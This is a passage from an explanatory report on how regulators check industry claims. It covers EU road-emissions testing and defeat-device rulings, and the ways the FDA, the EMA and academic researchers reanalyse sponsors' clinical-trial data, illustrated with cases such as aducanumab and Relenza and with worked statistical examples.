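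The Commission said it allowed higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory because portable instruments are less precise than fixed ones and manufacturers needed time to adapt. The factor of 2.1 mostly reflects the second reason, since no one claimed that portable instruments could be wrong by 110 per cent.

Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factors in the EU's General Court, which ruled for them on 13 December 2018. It held that the European Commission could not use a technical regulation to loosen a limit that the Parliament and the member states had set in law. The Commission appealed and also proposed writing the same factors, 2.1 and 1.43, into the law itself. In January 2022 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, set the judgment aside because the cities had no right to bring the case. It did not decide whether the factors were lawful.

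Better measurements of the instruments' errors did more to tighten the limit than the lawsuit did. The Commission lowered the final factor from 1.5 to 1.43 before it took effect. JRC reviews in 2020 and 2021 then supported a much smaller margin, which *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023) adopted. According to DieselNet's *EU TCMV approves Euro 6e amendments* (2022), the new rules treat the factor purely as a margin for measurement error.

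A car that measured 110 mg/km passed under the factor of 1.43 but fails under 1.10. If a PEMS is off by at most 10 per cent, that car actually emitted at least 100 mg/km, so the old margin allowed some real emissions above the limit. Regulators could tell how much only because a laboratory independent of the carmakers had measured the instruments' error.

### Checking cars that customers drive

A car must meet the road limit in any valid RDE test throughout its normal life, not only at approval. To check this, the maker and the authority that approved the model run in-service conformity tests on properly maintained cars already on the road, and separate national authorities must run market surveillance tests.

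Separate surveillance authorities matter because an approval authority that finds a fault is also criticising its own decision. The Commission and recognised third parties, such as independent laboratories that meet EU requirements, can run both kinds of check. Makers must give the third parties the data they need for the tests, but the third parties also need money and cars.

A road test can show that a car emits too much NOx without showing why, as with Fiat Chrysler's diesels. In Europe, the 2023 rules require a maker to supply a document, available to outside testers on request, that describes when and why the car weakens its emission controls. The document must be detailed enough for an independent tester to judge whether high emissions could come from a defeat device.

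Models approved since January 2025 must also signal through the diagnostic port when such a strategy is running. A tester can then match a jump in NOx to a change in strategy, though the signal comes from the maker's own software. A false signal would be hard to spot from one trip, but it would leave a jump in emissions with no explanation in the document.

Before 2017, a European diesel could emit several times its laboratory limit on the road without breaking any numerical rule. Now, if a car fails a road test, the authorities have a numerical limit to enforce. If checks reveal a violation, the European Commission can order a recall and fine the maker.

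### Euro 7 in late 2026

As of early October 2026, carmakers do not yet have to meet Euro 7, the next standard. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024) applies to new car models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. Small manufacturers have until July 2030. Carmakers can already apply for Euro 7 approval, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026), which amended the technical rules in July, sets out the categories. According to ERTICO's *Final countdown for Euro 6* (2026), the Commission was still finalising the last registration dates for Euro 6 cars after a committee meeting in March.

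The diesel NOx limit stays at 80 mg/km. The bigger changes concern how long cars must comply and who can see their emissions:

- Cars must meet the limits for eight years or 160,000 kilometres, and limits for gases that are 20 per cent looser for two more years or 40,000 more kilometres, whichever comes first.
- An on-board monitor must record NOx and soot, detect emissions of at least 2.5 times the limit and warn the driver. It must also send data anonymously over the air, so that authorities can check whole models.
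- National penalties must cover devices that make a dirty car look compliant, and falsified results from in-service tests.

An on-board monitor that flags NOx emissions above 2.5 times the limit would flag a diesel above 200 mg/km. It would have caught the average Euro 6 diesel in the British tests, which emitted 500 mg/km, but may miss one emitting 150 mg/km. Such monitors could cover far more cars than any testing programme, but carmakers install them, so authorities will need to compare some readings with those from an independent portable emissions measurement system (PEMS).

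Manufacturers still do much of the testing. For approval, they must run a demonstration road test and then sign a declaration that the other fuels, loads and versions of the model comply too. Later checks on cars in use are the main test of this self-certification.

### What happened to NOx after 2017

The Joint Research Centre reports that Euro 6 vehicles approved with the RDE procedure emit substantially less NOx than types approved earlier. Under the rule, a diesel at the 2016 British average of 500 mg/km had to cut its emissions by about two-thirds to reach 168 mg/km, and by over 80 per cent to reach 88 mg/km.

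Roadside remote sensing can check emissions without a test drive. An instrument shines a beam of light across the lane and measures the NOx and CO2 in each passing car's exhaust, while a camera reads the number plate to identify the model. One reading lasts under a second and is a poor measure of one car, but thousands of readings give a good average for a model or emissions standard. In Paris and Brussels, the TRUE project, which the ICCT co-founded, also found lower NOx from diesels approved under the road test than from earlier Euro 6 diesels. Drivers pass the instruments in their own cars, so a maker cannot prepare the vehicles. The results depend on the site, though, since cars emit more when driving uphill.

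A new laboratory test with stricter conditions took effect in September 2017, the same month as the road limit, and the European Commission (2017) phased in the two tests together. Makers told the British investigators that they had learned a great deal about controlling NOx over the previous ten years. After Volkswagen, they also had reason to fear lawsuits and bad publicity whatever the new rules required. A simple comparison of averages before and after 2017 cannot separate the effect of the road limit from the effects of these other changes.

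Some evidence does favour the road limit as the cause of the improvement. In 2014, Franco and colleagues found a diesel that met the Euro 6 limit on the road. The technology was therefore already on sale, but most makers were not getting similar results from it, so better technology alone would not explain why they caught up. The phase-in also allows a comparison. For two years, dealers could sell models approved under the old rules alongside models that had passed the road test, and both groups faced the same publicity and could use the same technology. The comparison is imperfect because makers chose when to submit each model and could rush the dirtiest ones through under the old rules.

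### Fuel consumption, which had no road limit

The EU limits makers' average CO2 using laboratory figures and has never set a road limit for an individual car's fuel consumption. Reynaert and Sallee found that the gap between official and real consumption in the Netherlands widened sharply after the EU announced its CO2 limits. In the ICCT's long-running comparison, which draws on several European countries, the gap similarly grew from about 8 per cent for cars from 2001 to 39 per cent for those from 2017.

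The new laboratory test brought the official figures closer to real ones, and seems to have closed much of the gap at once. In a later ICCT analysis of German drivers' fuel records, the gap was about 8 per cent for cars registered in 2018. By 2022 it had grown to about 14 per cent, as makers still found new ways to do well in the test.

The EU now has a more direct measurement, because new cars carry meters that record how much fuel the cars burn. In 2024 the Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24 per cent more fuel than their official figures, and diesels about 18 per cent more. These gaps are larger than the ICCT's for Germany, but the two sources cover different cars and drivers, so the difference does not show a trend.

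Plug-in hybrids had by far the largest gap, with real emissions about three and a half times the official figure. The official test assumes a share of electric driving, called the utility factor, and many owners charge their cars less often than it assumes. ICCT's *Euro 6e* (2022) shows the Commission lowering the assumed share for a given battery range in steps, by raising the distance used to calculate it from 800 kilometres to 2,200 and then 4,260. The Commission also planned to revise the factor using real driving data from the on-board meters.

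The contrast with NOx suggests that a limit on the road result matters, and that a more realistic laboratory test may not be enough by itself. The comparison is rough, because drivers affect fuel consumption in ways makers can't control, and annual CO2 targets give makers a continuing reason to lower the official figure. The scandal was also about NOx, so makers had more to fear from a high NOx reading than from disappointing fuel economy.

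### Driving outside the test's limits

A maker that knows the RDE boundaries can tune a car to run clean inside them. The test does not cover driving at −10°C, above 1,300 metres, or so harshly that the trip is invalid. Later versions include a cold start in the urban part, but the test still does not cover a five-minute drive, in which the catalyst may never warm up. Outside the boundaries no numerical road limit applies, and the main protection is the ban on defeat devices.

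The main dispute was about temperature. In the British programme, cars generally emitted more NOx on colder days. Manufacturers explained that they send less exhaust gas back into the engine in the cold because moisture and soot can clog the valve and pipes. The Department for Transport said it had seen evidence supporting this explanation. But the official laboratory test ran at 20 to 30°C, while the average outdoor temperature in Britain is 9°C, so an emissions control that weakens in cool air could be weak for much of the year.

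Like American law, EU law makes an exception for devices that protect the engine from damage or accident. In December 2020, the Court of Justice held that this exception covers sudden and exceptional damage but not gradual clogging and ageing of the engine.

In July 2022 the court ruled that Volkswagen had installed a defeat device in an update meant to remove its original cheating software. The new software kept exhaust recirculation fully working only between 15 and 33°C and below 1,000 metres. The court added that a defeat device is unlawful, even if it prevents sudden damage, when it would have to operate for most of the year in normal European driving.

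These rulings apply to driving that no RDE test would count, but a high emissions reading is not enough to enforce them. An authority or a court must establish what the software does and when, and whether the engine really needs protection. The maker's documents and the signal from the diagnostic port should make that easier for newer models.

Euro 7 replaces the old wording with a ban on "manipulation devices", which are design features that make a car fail the requirements in use while appearing to comply in a test. The Parliament and member states asked for a broad reading in line with the court's earlier rulings. But the Euro 7 limits apply under defined test conditions, so a maker could argue that a car that pollutes heavily at −10°C breaks no requirement. The courts will probably have to decide how far the ban extends beyond the test.

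## How the FDA reanalyses a sponsor's trial data

Investigators caught Volkswagen by retesting its cars' emissions under different conditions. Drug reviewers cannot rerun a trial, so they rely mostly on reanalysing its raw data, which US rules require the sponsor to supply.

### What a sponsor must submit

Under eCFR's *Content and format of an NDA*, a New Drug Application generally contains a summary, five or six technical sections, drug samples, proposed labelling and two kinds of patient record. These are case report tabulations, which list the data on each patient, and case report forms, which staff at a trial site fill in for each patient. The sponsor must include the forms for every patient who died during a trial or left it because of a side effect, and the FDA can ask for others. For each controlled trial, the sponsor must also supply a description of the statistical analyses and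 the protocol, which sets out who may join, what treatment they get and what the trial measures.

Sponsors normally fix those analyses in a statistical analysis plan before anyone knows which patients received the drug. The plan names the primary endpoint (the main outcome), the test to apply to it and how to handle missing data. Without a plan, a sponsor could try many analyses and report the most favourable one. If a drug does nothing and a sponsor runs 20 independent analyses, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 64 per cent. Analyses of a single trial overlap, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 5 per cent.

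For trials that began after 17 December 2016, sponsors must submit the data in standard electronic formats. One format holds the data much as the trial sites collected them, another holds the data after the sponsor has prepared them for analysis (for example, by marking each patient as a success or a failure), and a third covers animal studies. The FDA's *Study Data Technical Conformance Guide* (2026) gives detailed instructions but is not binding, so a sponsor may use another approach that satisfies the law. Sponsors also send the programs that produced their main results, and the FDA added detail on these programs to the guide in 2016.

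The two clinical formats let a reviewer check each step separately. The reviewer can rerun the sponsor's test on the prepared data to see whether it gives the reported result, and rebuild the prepared data from the collected data to see whether the sponsor dropped or reclassified any participants.

### Inside a statistical review

The FDA gives its statisticians a template for their reviews, the *Biostatistics New Drug Application Review Template* (2005). Under the template, a reviewer lists the relevant trials, explains which ones got a full review, and judges the quality and integrity of the data. The reviewer then looks for weaknesses in each trial's design and checks whether the treatment groups were similar at the start.

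Next, the reviewer tests the sponsor's main analysis against alternatives. The reviewer checks how many patients dropped out and why, whether the sponsor filled in their missing results in a reasonable way, and whether it changed the primary endpoint, added patients or looked at the results partway through. The reviewer also compares results by sex, race and age, and sometimes by region. If a drug appears to work in only one country, the difference may be real, but it may also be due to chance or to the way that country's sites ran the trial.

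According to *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, a medical reviewer whose reanalysis gives a different answer from the sponsor's is likely to ask the statistician for a statistical reanalysis. Pharmacologists also consult statisticians about tumours in long-term animal studies.

An FDA statistician who reaches a different conclusion from the sponsor must explain why. The template also requires reviewers to weigh well-controlled trials that found no effect, so a sponsor can't rely only on the successful ones. Under the 2005 version, statisticians were to describe the strength of the evidence but not recommend for or against approval. Approval also depends on side effects, how serious the disease is and what other treatments exist.

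Electronic data made much of this work practical. *FDA's Review Process for New Drug Applications* (2003), from the HHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog of the FDA's parent department, described reviewers starting to run analyses they had previously asked the sponsor to run. Only about a third of applications were fully electronic at that time.

### How six dropouts can change a result

In an invented trial, 100 patients take a drug and 100 take a placebo. A patient counts as a success if their symptoms have halved after six months. Fifteen patients drop out of the drug group, many because of nausea, and eight drop out of the placebo group. The sponsor judges each dropout by their last recorded score, which makes five of the drug dropouts and one of the placebo dropouts successes. In total, it reports 50 successes on the drug and 35 on the placebo.

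To test the difference, a statistician divides it by its standard error, a measure of how much the difference would vary by chance:

z = (a − b) / √(p × (1 − p) × (1/n + 1/m))

a and b are the success rates in the two groups, n and m are the numbers of patients in them, and p is the success rate of both groups combined. If the drug does nothing, z will fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 only about 5 per cent of the time, and by convention a result outside that range is called significant.

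For the sponsor's figures, p is 0.425 and the standard error is √(0.425 × 0.575 × 0.02), or 0.0699. Then z = 0.15/0.0699 = 2.15, which is significant.

The FDA reviewer argues that a patient who stopped taking the drug because of nausea has not been treated successfully, so the reviewer counts all dropouts as failures. That leaves 45 successes against 34. The pooled success rate p is now 0.395, the standard error is 0.0691, and z = 0.11/0.0691 = 1.59, which is not significant.

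| Treatment of dropouts | Successes on drug | Successes on placebo | z | Chance of a difference this large if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use the last recorded score | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 2.15 | 3.2% |
| Leave them out | 45 of 85 | 34 of 92 | 2.14 | 3.3% |
| Count them as failures | 45 of 100 | 34 of 100 | 1.59 | 11% |

Reclassifying only two of the five drug patients would have been enough to make the result statistically non-significant, since 48 successes against 35 gives a z of 1.87. Excluding the dropouts favours the drug here because it removes the patients who could not tolerate it.

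None of the three methods is always right. Counting someone who moved to another city as a treatment failure could make the drug look less effective than it is. If the plan specified in advance that dropouts were failures, the sponsor broke its plan and the third row is the trial's result. If the plan specified the last recorded score, the first row is the result, but the reviewer knows that the finding depends on a few people. The drug still leads by 11 points in the third row, so a reviewer could reasonably ask for a larger trial.

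### Invented patients and missing trials

Reanalysis will usually miss an investigator who invents patients and gives them plausible scores. A careless investigator may leave traces that a careful one can avoid, such as too little variation between patients or the same blood pressure again and again. The auditors' readings in Gujarat left a similar trace when they bunched below the limit.

FDA inspectors visit trial sites and compare the submitted data with source records, such as hospital charts, laboratory reports and signed consent forms. They can check whether a patient existed, had the disease and came to the clinic on the date in the file. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that the FDA may inspect a sample of sites, so most go unvisited.

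The agency's reviewers and inspectors choose the sample partly from data that sponsors supply for each site. They look for sites that enrolled many patients, reported unusually good results, broke the protocol often or recorded suspiciously few side effects. They also consider each investigator's past inspections and financial ties to the sponsor.

Random visits alone would work badly here, as they did in Gujarat. If three of a trial's 200 sites invent data, ten random visits have only about a 14 per cent chance of reaching any of them. Favouring large sites also protects the result, because a site with 160 of a trial's 1,600 patients can change the average, while a site with 8 hardly can. An investigator who invents a few patients at a small site may escape notice, but is less likely than one at a large site to get an ineffective drug approved.

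Inspectors visiting trial sites cannot find a trial that the sponsor left out of the application. Sponsors must report all their studies, and the FDA already knows about trials in the United States because sponsors must get its clearance before testing an unapproved drug on people. Clinical trial registries help it find others. The agency is most likely to miss a study that a company ran abroad and never registered, and the company can be penalized for the omission only if someone discovers it.

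### A shorter trial in print than in the file

A trial's full data can support a narrower claim than the published results, even when nobody has falsified anything. In 2000 a medical journal published results from a trial of about 8,000 people who took celecoxib, an arthritis painkiller, or one of two older drugs. The article covered the first six months and reported fewer ulcers and ulcer complications combined with celecoxib. The drug's sponsor asked the FDA to change the label's warning about stomach damage.

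Some patients stayed in the trial for more than a year, and the FDA had their later data too. Its reviews, released in 2001, found no statistically significant advantage over the whole trial on the planned main outcome, ulcer complications alone. Readers of the journal article couldn't have reached that conclusion, because the article left out the later months. The agency kept the warning on the label.

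### How often reviewers disagree

After it approves a new drug, the FDA must publish the reviews behind the decision. MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, looked for disagreements in the reviews of all 174 novel drugs approved from 2011 to 2015. They counted a disagreement when reviewers or managers differed about whether to approve a drug, for which patients, or on what conditions.

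They found at least one disagreement for 42 drugs, or 24 per cent. Twelve drugs had disputes about whether to approve them at all, 10 about which patients should get them, and 35 about conditions such as safety warnings, further studies or the wording of the label, with some drugs counted more than once. Eleven of the 12 drugs whose approval was disputed went on sale with a requirement for further study or a programme to manage their risks, so a dissent may have affected the terms of an approval even when it did not stop it.

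Nearly 90 per cent of the individual disagreements were between different disciplines or involved managers. Statistical reviewers took part in four of the disputes over approval and opposed approval in three. Office directors took part in five and opposed it in none. The sample contains only approved drugs, so this pattern may not mean that managers tend to overrule cautious reviewers. The FDA doesn't publish the same package when a manager blocks a drug that reviewers wanted to approve, so the study could not count such cases.

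MacGregor and colleagues also missed disputes that nobody wrote down. They counted disagreements among FDA staff, so the 24 per cent does not measure how often a reanalysis changed the sponsor's result. It would leave out cases in which the reviewers all agreed that the sponsor had made an error.

The inspector general's 2003 report suggests that some disputes go unrecorded. In a survey of FDA drug reviewers, 21 per cent said their workplace allowed differing scientific opinions only to a small extent or not at all, which the report linked partly to deadlines. Fifty-eight per cent thought six months was too short for a priority review, but only 25 per cent thought ten months was too short for a standard one. Still, 78 per cent were confident in the agency's decisions about whether drugs work.

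The percentages are a poor guide to the FDA today because fewer than half of the reviewers answered the survey, and it is more than 20 years old. The report also described a tension, which still exists, between the agency's roles in advising sponsors and judging their applications. Its drug centre held 1,021 formal meetings with sponsors in the 2001 financial year, and most reviewers and sponsors thought these meetings improved the applications.

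### Aducanumab

The review of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab tested how far such advice can go. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identically designed trials, called 301 and 302. Public Citizen's *Letter to the FDA Regarding the Review of Biogen’s BLA for Aducanumab* (2020) gives their sizes as 1,653 and 1,643 patients. All the patients had early Alzheimer's and received a low dose, a high dose or a placebo over 18 months. The drug removes amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain that many researchers believe drive the disease.

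In March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials because an interim analysis of data up to December 2018 predicted that they would fail. When data from the following months were included, patients on the high dose in 302 declined by 0.39 points less than those on placebo, on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning. This was a statistically significant 22 per cent reduction in decline (p = 0.012). In 301, patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo.

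The FDA's Office of Neuroscience thought trial 302 might be exceptionally persuasive. Agency records in the House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' *Aduhelm Investigation* (2022) show that the office and Biogen agreed to set up a joint working group, whose leaders planned to speak twice a week. The group's first task was to complete the trials "virtually", using statistical models to estimate what they would have shown had they continued. It then looked for reasons trial 301 had failed.

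Most of that second stage was not part of the original plan. One analysis matched patients who had received more than eight uninterrupted full doses with similar patients on placebo. In that comparison, the drug seemed to work about equally well in both trials. But patients were not randomly assigned to complete that many doses. Those who do may be healthier than those who don't, and matching can correct only for measured differences.

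FDA statisticians, led on this application by Tristan Massie, rejected most of the explanations. The table shows the exchange as recorded in the minutes of an internal council meeting.

| Argument for the drug | Statisticians' reply |
|---|---|
| By chance, the high-dose group in 301 contained more patients who declined very fast | Removing three of the four outliers did not change the result |
| Carriers of a risk gene began on a lower dose, and fewer of them in 301 went on to get many full doses | Non-carriers had the full dose throughout, yet generally responded less than carriers |
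| Groups that lost more plaque declined less | Among individual patients in 302, the two had little or no correlation |
| A useless drug would almost never produce this overall pattern of results | The simulations gave more weight to secondary outcomes after the results were known, and left out some kinds of false positive |

The two sides also disputed missing data. The statisticians did not accept that patients with missing results were like those who stayed, and warned that with 70 per cent missing, any bias in the model could grow. The agency's clinical pharmacologists answered that the effect on their dose analysis was negligible. According to the minutes, the background papers also showed that trial 301 was sensitive to outliers across a range of definitions, so the statisticians' reply in the first row of the table is less decisive than it looks. Their central objection was that only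 the planned analyses were valid, and those gave one positive trial and one negative one.

FDA inspectors checked whether, after the trials stopped, Biogen had seen which patients received the drug and let this affect the remaining data. They audited sites that had taken part in both trials and found no sign of it. The final analysis also excluded data collected after the March announcement.

### Who took part, and who decided

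The statisticians helped with the first stage of the joint work but had little part in the second. Massie told an internal FDA review that the neurology division had said his team was no longer needed. He had concluded by September 2019 that the evidence was insufficient, and presented that conclusion to his own office. The neuroscience office said it understood how deep the disagreement was only about ten days before papers were due for an outside advisory committee, which met in November 2020. The statisticians said they had raised their objections repeatedly.

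The FDA and Biogen wrote the advisory committee's main briefing document together. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees, 2022) reports that FDA staff asked Biogen to move an agency-drafted paragraph into the company's own section. Massie still told the advisory committee that there was "no compelling, substantial evidence" of an effect, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported. No member voted for the drug. *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab in Alzheimer's Disease* (Emerson, 2022) reports ten votes against and one abstention.

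In spring 2021 most members of a senior FDA council also judged that the evidence did not meet the standard for ordinary approval, and most recommended a third trial. One senior official raised the option of accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant based on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Sponsors must then run another trial to confirm the benefit. The agency approved aducanumab this way on 7 June 2021, on evidence that it removed plaque.

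Dunn (2021), who headed the neuroscience office, explained in the published summary why the FDA granted accelerated approval. The clinical reviewer and the clinical pharmacologists had recommended ordinary approval, while the statistical reviewers had opposed approval. Dunn accepted that the failure of Study 301 left real uncertainty about whether patients benefited, and argued that accelerated approval existed for such cases.

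The review therefore narrowed Biogen's claim from a drug that slows decline to one that removes plaque and may slow decline. But the first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The House committees found that Biogen accepted this label despite its own doubts about how broad it was, and asked for a narrower one only after the drug had gone on sale and drawn public criticism.

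The committees counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019. Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposed approval, called the relationship regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates. The group said separate analyses by the sponsor and the agency were critical to an independent review.

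The FDA's internal review found that the contacts went beyond the norm in some respects but were appropriate given an unusual set of data and a disease with few treatments. It criticized the joint briefing document because the agency's own offices disagreed. After the House report, the FDA told Fortune that frequent contact with companies is part of its job, and Biogen said it stood by the integrity of its actions.

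Who attended the meetings matters more than how many there were. Frequent contact helped FDA staff understand complicated data, and the planned analysis of 302 was positive regardless of who ran it. But the officials who had worked with Biogen on the explanations for 301 also led the assessment of those explanations, so the check was not fully independent. The statisticians were more detached, but they could only record their objections, not block approval.

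Another trial could have settled the scientific question. Biogen began one as a condition of approval but abandoned it in 2024, when it discontinued the drug to spend its money elsewhere.

Public Citizen had proposed a firewall, under which staff who work closely with a sponsor before it applies would take no part in reviewing the application. A firewall would have separated the two roles in this case, but the new reviewers would have had to learn the data from scratch within months. The House committees asked only for proper records of every substantive contact and rules on when the FDA may write a briefing document with a sponsor. In August 2022 the FDA told them that it was still carrying out similar recommendations from its own review.

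## Reanalyses in Europe and by academic researchers

The FDA can reanalyse a sponsor's trials because American rules require sponsors to include the raw data in their applications. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, has usually assessed the sponsor's analyses without rerunning them. The two agencies judge many of the same drugs, often on the same trials, so comparing their decisions gives some idea of what raw data add to a review. Academic researchers have also obtained data from sponsors and repeated the analyses, but their results depend heavily on which trials they could get.

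### What European assessors receive

The EMA's main scientific committee gives an opinion on each application, and the European Commission then makes the decision. Committee members called rapporteurs lead the assessment, with teams at their national medicines agencies.

Companies normally send clinical summaries, or individual patients' data as PDF listings, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*. A listing may include every patient, but an assessor can't run a statistical test on a PDF. An assessor who doubts the sponsor's handling of dropouts therefore asks for a further analysis, and the sponsor's statisticians write the program and send back the output.

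According to EMA's *Questions and Answers about the clinical study data proof-of-concept pilot for industry* (2025), existing law allows the committee to ask a company for the underlying data, and the company must then answer fully and promptly. But a European assessor first has to suspect something from the summaries, whereas an FDA reviewer already has the data and may find a problem just by exploring them.

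### The pilot since 2022

In 2022 the EMA began a pilot in which companies volunteer to submit patient-level data in electronic form with their applications. The pilot aimed to include about ten applications over two to three years. Assessors use the data to check a drug's benefits and side effects, to model how its effect depends on the dose, and to choose which trial sites to inspect.

The assessors decide which analyses to run and may repeat the company's or add their own. National agencies, EMA staff or a contractor (the Danish Medicines Agency's data centre) run them. The company has no say beforehand, but it sees the method and the results and can respond. The committee can include the results in its public assessment report, marked as the agency's own analysis.

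An application enters the pilot only if both the company and the rapporteurs agree. Once a company has confirmed its participation, it can't withdraw except in circumstances beyond its control. This rule stops a company from leaving when an analysis goes badly, but the company can still keep a weak application out of the pilot.

The pilot had included five applications by December 2023 and ten by June 2025. *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (Psarelli, 2025) lists the first ten: six full applications for new authorisations, two for biosimilars (close copies of existing biological medicines) and two for changes to medicines already on sale. By December 2025 the pilot had included thirteen (EMA, *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)*, 2026).

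The agency surveyed participants in December 2023. Psarelli (2024), in *Clinical study data pilot*, reports 60 participants and a response rate of over 60 per cent. In EMA's interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, 83 per cent of respondents saw added value for assessment in at least one of several areas, such as a better understanding of the application or fewer questions to the company. Ninety-three per cent saw added value for choosing inspection sites. Respondents thought statistical reanalysis was most useful for complex applications and for drugs whose benefits and risks were closely balanced. They also reported that European agencies needed more statistical programmers and knew too little about the standard data formats.

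The survey collected opinions about five applications, and "at least one area" is an easy standard to meet. It can't show whether any decision would have been different without the data. The EU already appoints a rapporteur and a co-rapporteur to most applications, so the EMA could test this by giving the data to only one of the two teams and comparing their first assessments.

The agency now calls the pilot successful. The pilot was still open to volunteers in August 2026, and the agency planned a follow-up report for the last quarter of that year. The agency has also linked the pilot to a reform of EU pharmaceutical law that the European Commission proposed in 2023, which would have companies submit patient-level data with every first application for a medicine. In June 2025 Psarelli still described the agency's work on this as preparation for "potential implementation".

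The EU published the reform on 3 December 2026 (EMA, 2026), and it enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of it applies only 24 months later (Arthur Cox, *EU Pharma Package*, 2026), which fits the date in Pink Sheet's headline, *EMA Eyes 2028 For US-Style Routine Submission Of Clinical Trial Raw Data*. Until then, European assessors will mostly have patient-level data in usable form only when a company volunteers them or the committee asks for them.

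### Whether raw data change decisions

The EMA and the FDA jointly compared their decisions on 107 applications and found that they agreed on more than 90 per cent. This agreement is only weak evidence that reanalysis rarely matters, even though the EMA usually decides without it.

Two agencies that approve most applications will often agree, whatever their methods. Suppose each independently approves a random 95 per cent of applications. They both approve 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25 per cent, and both refuse another 0.25 per cent, so they agree on 90.5 per cent by chance. Real agencies don't decide at random, but we can learn little from a high rate of agreement unless refusals are common.

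The FDA's reanalysis may also improve the applications the EMA receives. A company that wants to sell a drug in both markets usually runs one set of large trials for both. If it expects the FDA to rebuild its results from the patient data, it has a reason to analyse the data honestly, which also makes its European application more reliable. The agencies would then agree on approvals because the FDA's reanalysis works. If the FDA stopped reanalysing, the agencies might still agree on most drugs while both approved more of them on misleading analyses.

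The EMA sometimes knows the FDA's decision before making its own. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the two agencies agreed closely on these drugs, especially since 2009, and that European approval came a median of about 12 months after American approval. European assessors can therefore often read the FDA's published reviews before finishing their own.

Agencies can also reach the same decision after analyzing the evidence differently. *FDA first to global follow-on* examined cancer drugs that the FDA had approved through its faster procedures and other agencies approved later. In 19 of the 28 European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis, a difference that a count of approvals would miss.

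### Relenza's two labels

According to its American labelling, the flu drug Relenza has not been proven to reduce the complications of flu, while the opposite is true according to its European labelling. The researchers Shai Mulinari and Courtney Davis investigated why, and Brennan (2017) summarises their findings in *Why Don't EMA and FDA Speak With the Same Voice on Flu Treatments?* Mulinari and Davis attribute part of the difference to the FDA's "probing and meticulous review practices". Its reviewers refused to pool the results of separate trials as the manufacturer wanted, were wary of results in subgroups of patients, and insisted on strict statistical analyses.

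An invented example shows why pooling matters. Three trials each give a drug to 200 patients and a placebo to 200. Complications occur in 20, 22 and 21 patients on the drug and in 28, 29 and 30 on the placebo.

| | Complications on drug | Complications on placebo | z (above 1.96 counts as significant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 20 of 200 | 28 of 200 | 1.2 |
| Trial 2 | 22 of 200 | 29 of 200 | 1.0 |
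| Trial 3 | 21 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 1.3 |
| All three pooled | 63 of 600 | 87 of 600 | 2.1 |

No single trial shows a significant effect, but the pooled figures do. Pooling can reveal a small effect because it includes more patients, and it is a sound method if the trials are alike and the pooling was planned in advance. It misleads if the sponsor chose which trials to combine after seeing the results, or if complications were counted differently across the trials. A reviewer needs the details of each trial to tell which is the case.

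Relenza is only one drug, and the agencies' different habits of judgement may explain their disagreement as much as their access to data does. A cautious reviewer could have refused to pool the trials after reading only the summaries. Still, the case shows that comparing only approval decisions misses real disagreements, because both authorities approved the drug and then told doctors different things about it.

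Mulinari and Davis also criticise the regulators, including Sweden's agency, for not making their positions clear. In the medical debate that followed, people on both sides cited the FDA's judgement in support of conflicting views. Mulinari and Davis conclude that resources are wasted if nobody uses regulators' assessments.

*Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes a more recent comparison, in which researchers at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences checked published trial reports for three cancer drugs against the FDA's reviews. For the prostate cancer treatment olaparib, the FDA saw signs of worse outcomes in patients without a variation in the BRCA genes, and it restricted approval to patients with the variation. Readers could not have found those signs in the published report.

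For sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, the FDA found that the investigators' readings of scans favoured the drug and that the company had triggered new readings that altered an interim result. The published articles had reported only that more patients dropped out early from one group than the other. The FDA did not revoke the drug's approval, so its analysis affected what doctors could learn more than the decision itself.

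The researchers chose these three drugs from advisory committee meetings, which the FDA holds for only 5 to 10 per cent of new approvals and usually for difficult cases, so the three examples can't show how often reanalysis matters for an ordinary drug. The researchers also compare the FDA with journal reviewers, who typically see only what the authors submit. A European assessor with several thousand pages of study reports sees far more and might have noticed some of the same problems.

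### Sixty-two trials behind European approvals

Outside researchers can also check a trial if they can get the data. The EMA has published clinical reports on new medicines since 2015 and planned to publish patient-level data as a second step, but by 2022 it had not set a date for that step. Researchers therefore have to ask the sponsors for patient-level data.

In *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency*, Siebert, Gaba and colleagues (2022) identified 292 main trials behind medicines approved from 2017 to 2019 and drew 62 at random. They wrote to each sponsor up to four times.

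They designed the reanalysis so that the published result could not guide it:

1. One researcher collected the patient data, the protocol and its amendments for each trial.
2. A second researcher, who had not seen any report of the trial or the sponsor's analysis plan, worked out the main analysis from the protocol and ran it.
3. The first researcher and a third, neither of whom had run the reanalysis, compared the outcome with the published result and judged whether the conclusion still held.

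For double-blind trials, the second researcher used the last version of the protocol from before anyone learned which patients had received the drug. For open-label trials, where doctors and patients know the treatment all along, the researcher used the first version, because a sponsor could have changed the main outcome after seeing how patients fared.

Sponsors shared data for 10 of the 62 trials, or 16 per cent. The median wait was 253 days, partly because of legal review on the researchers' side. On reanalysis, the conclusions held for all 23 main outcomes in the ten trials. None of the trials had changed its main outcome from the original protocol, though one report exaggerated the drug's benefit.

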